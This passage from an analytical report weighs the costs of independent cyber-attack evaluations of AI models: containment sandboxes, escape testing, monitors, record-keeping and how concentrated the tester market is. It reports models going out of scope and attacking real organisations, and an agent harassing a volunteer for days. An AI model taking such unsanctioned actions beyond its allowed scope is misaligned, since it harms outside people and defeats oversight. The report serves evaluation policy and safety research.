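Nobody has said who would pay if a victim sued. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether affected organisations were considering legal action, and whether police had contacted the companies about possible computer misuse offences. None answered. An AI developer could survive an expensive lawsuit, but a university department might not want to risk one for a paper. There are no public prices for insuring this kind of test, so the worked budget leaves insurance out.

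### What stricter containment adds to the bill

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. The tester should then have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, an automated monitor must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

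If two engineers needed two months to build the sandbox and the monitor, the work would cost $36,700 at the salary in the worked budget. If each new model then needed 40 hours of supervised escape testing, that would cost about $2,500 per model, including $400 of model usage. With the engineering cost spread over ten models, the two together would add about $6,200 to each assessment.

| Range | Cost per assessment | With stricter containment | Increase |
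|---|---|---|---|
| Windows range, four people for five months | $35,600 | $41,800 | 17% |
| Quick Linux range, two people for one month | $12,200 | $18,400 | 51% |

These figures leave out the monitor's own model usage. Containment appears to reduce the advantage of cheap ranges, because a dangerous model needs the same sandbox whichever network it attacks. A group testing only one model on the quick Linux range would pay $39,200 for containment, more than twice the $18,300 cost of building the range.

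Monitoring could also distort the results. Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in 1,000, about a quarter of 300-action runs would end early, and the model would look weaker than it is. To limit this to one run in 100, the monitor could wrongly stop no more than about one action in 30,000.

A small tester can't rely on a record without incidents either. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A tester that does 120 runs, as in the worked budget, would have about a 1% chance of seeing such an incident even if its sandbox had the same fault. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an incident, which would cost $5 million at $168 each. This is a good reason to have the model search for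 a way out of the sandbox, as Anthropic asks, instead of waiting for an accident.

One of Anthropic's conditions is that testers should confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to go out of scope. This is hard to do for the most realistic ranges. Nobody could have confirmed that Zero Energy was solvable before its first use. A tester who applied the condition strictly would choose ranges with a known path to completion, like those in SpecterOps' catalogue, and would miss the kind of test that produced the most striking result of 2026.

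Cutting off the internet also reduces realism. Irregular argues that some scenarios make little sense without it, because real attackers use it. Anthropic will consider allowing access if it can agree with the tester on a reliable way to stop a run that leaves its scope. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access, so at least some ranges work without it.

### Whether the pattern fits the cost explanation

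If cost keeps outside organisations from running end-to-end assessments, they should be running them on cheap ranges but not on expensive ones. The published results can be sorted by range and by the kind of access to the model.

| | Released models | Unreleased models, or models with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap range | Fudan, Peking University and its partners, Carnegie Mellon | Nobody outside the developers |
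| Expensive or custom range | AISI | AISI and Irregular |

The column for released models fits the prediction well. Universities appear where they can build with containers and public parts. Nobody except AISI has published a test on a hardened Windows network, even though anyone can download an open-weight model to test. *Synthetic APTs* also fits, since it used a ready-made Active Directory network from a commercial platform. The price paid isn't public, but the case suggests that build cost, or the staff time behind it, is an obstacle.

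Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason that no independent group has published a test of an unreleased model on Fudan's eight ranges. The ranges are free to download, and GPT-5.5's 24 attempts at them would have cost at most about $2,100 in model usage. The obvious explanation is that developers don't give unreleased models to university groups, whatever range those groups use.

Four of the richest AI companies all hired the same contractor, Irregular, although each could have afforded to build many ranges like the $249,300 one in the worked budget. They probably wanted outside expertise and scenarios that already existed. Irregular had raised $80 million, and a Windows range would have cost about 0.3% of that. Sequoia, one of its main investors, praised the firm's "unprecedented access" to AI companies.

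Cost and access are partly linked, since a developer is more likely to trust a tester that has paid for good containment. But cheaper ranges alone would mostly lead to more tests of released models. More independent tests of unreleased models would require developers to give more outside testers access.

### Whether concentration does harm

Independent checks matter because developers can miss problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not show how badly its models could behave in the July incidents. It began looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Having more testers who publish their failures would probably uncover such problems sooner.

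When several companies use the same contractor, one mistake by the contractor can also affect them all. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would tell us something about what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a supplier management problem. For months, the public could not tell which had happened. Irregular held back its account until all the affected customers had commented, so their timetables determined when everyone else learned that the cases were connected. AISI, which had no client to wait for, published its report a week after it detected its incident.

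Suppliers also overlap. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises a "neutral, independently operated proving ground" to both AI developers and governments. Girard reports in the newsletter *Agents* that AISI built its advanced single tasks with two specialist firms, one of them Irregular. If that is right, a government institute and the companies it checks were partly relying on the same people's idea of what makes a test hard.

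The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that outside evaluators work for the companies they assess, which largely set the test conditions, and that no independent regulator checks whether the environment is safe.

The two main outside testers also seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". At Zero Energy, the same model broke into a hardened network in every run it completed. The findings may be compatible, because Irregular probably meant its hardest single systems, and AISI had switched off Credential Guard and accidentally given the model a head start. A third tester with comparable access could help settle this, but none has published a result.

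Security is one argument for having only a few organizations run end-to-end assessments. Each new tester adds another place where a capable model runs without its safeguards. AISI has its own security team, yet an agent it was running still harassed a volunteer on the internet for days. A less experienced tester might not have noticed the traffic that revealed what the agent was doing.

However, unsanctioned action occurred in 8% of AISI's runs and in fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's, which makes AISI's rate more than 800 times as high. The two bodies may not count incidents in the same way, and AISI used models and prompts that made incidents more likely. Even so, how testers set up their runs seems to affect the risk far more than how many testers there are. Ten testers with sealed sandboxes would probably do less damage than one with an open internet connection.

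Comparability is a better argument for having only a few testers. AISI gives rival companies' models the same tasks, with the same budgets. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Laboratories that each used their own private test suite could not have produced that ranking. Experience also helps, because a team that has watched hundreds of runs is better at recognising a shortcut or a broken prompt. Anthropic says that partnerships with government work best when the technical teams cooperate closely.

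These arguments justify keeping unsafeguarded models in a few well-protected places, but not letting the same few firms design the ranges or leaving the test environments without outside inspection. An outsider could check a sandbox, or write a new scenario for AISI to run, without access to the model.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The cheapest proposals concern records. SC Media's commentary recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment's version and network access, the targets and the model's safeguard settings. Contracts would require testers to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Customers could also ask testers to check their old runs for faults discovered later.

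Storage would cost very little. At 10 kilobytes per record, all of Anthropic's 141,000 runs would take up 1.4 gigabytes. Full logs are larger, but at about four bytes per token, even a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median at Zero Energy would take up less than 300 megabytes. The expense is in engineering the system to make these records automatically. If that took one person two months, it would cost about $18,300, half as much as the sandbox and monitor in the estimate above.

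An outside inspection of the test environment before each major evaluation would cost more, but still little compared with the range. Two specialists working for a week at £1,000 a day each would cost £10,000. They might well have noticed an open internet connection, but would have been less likely to notice that an invented company name matched an obscure domain. Irregular warns that somebody can register a matching domain after testers check the name, so they have to repeat the check before every run.

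AISI and Anthropic both say they plan to have METR independently review their incidents. METR didn't run the tests, but it can review the incidents only after the damage is done. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published what the reviews will cost. Irregular is writing a white paper on containing models safely, though it won't be binding, and OpenAI promised in August to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on common practices. Shared rules would save newcomers from having to work out their own.

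None of these measures would add a tester, but a developer could add one by giving another group the access AISI already has. Twelve runs would cost the developer between about $2,000 and $5,100 in model usage at Zero Energy's prices, and the new group would need roughly $39,200 for containment on its first model. If AISI let the group use one of its existing ranges, the total would be less than a fifth of the cost of building the Windows range in the worked budget. Because the group would still depend on AISI's design, its results would check how AISI runs its tests more than what AISI chooses to test.
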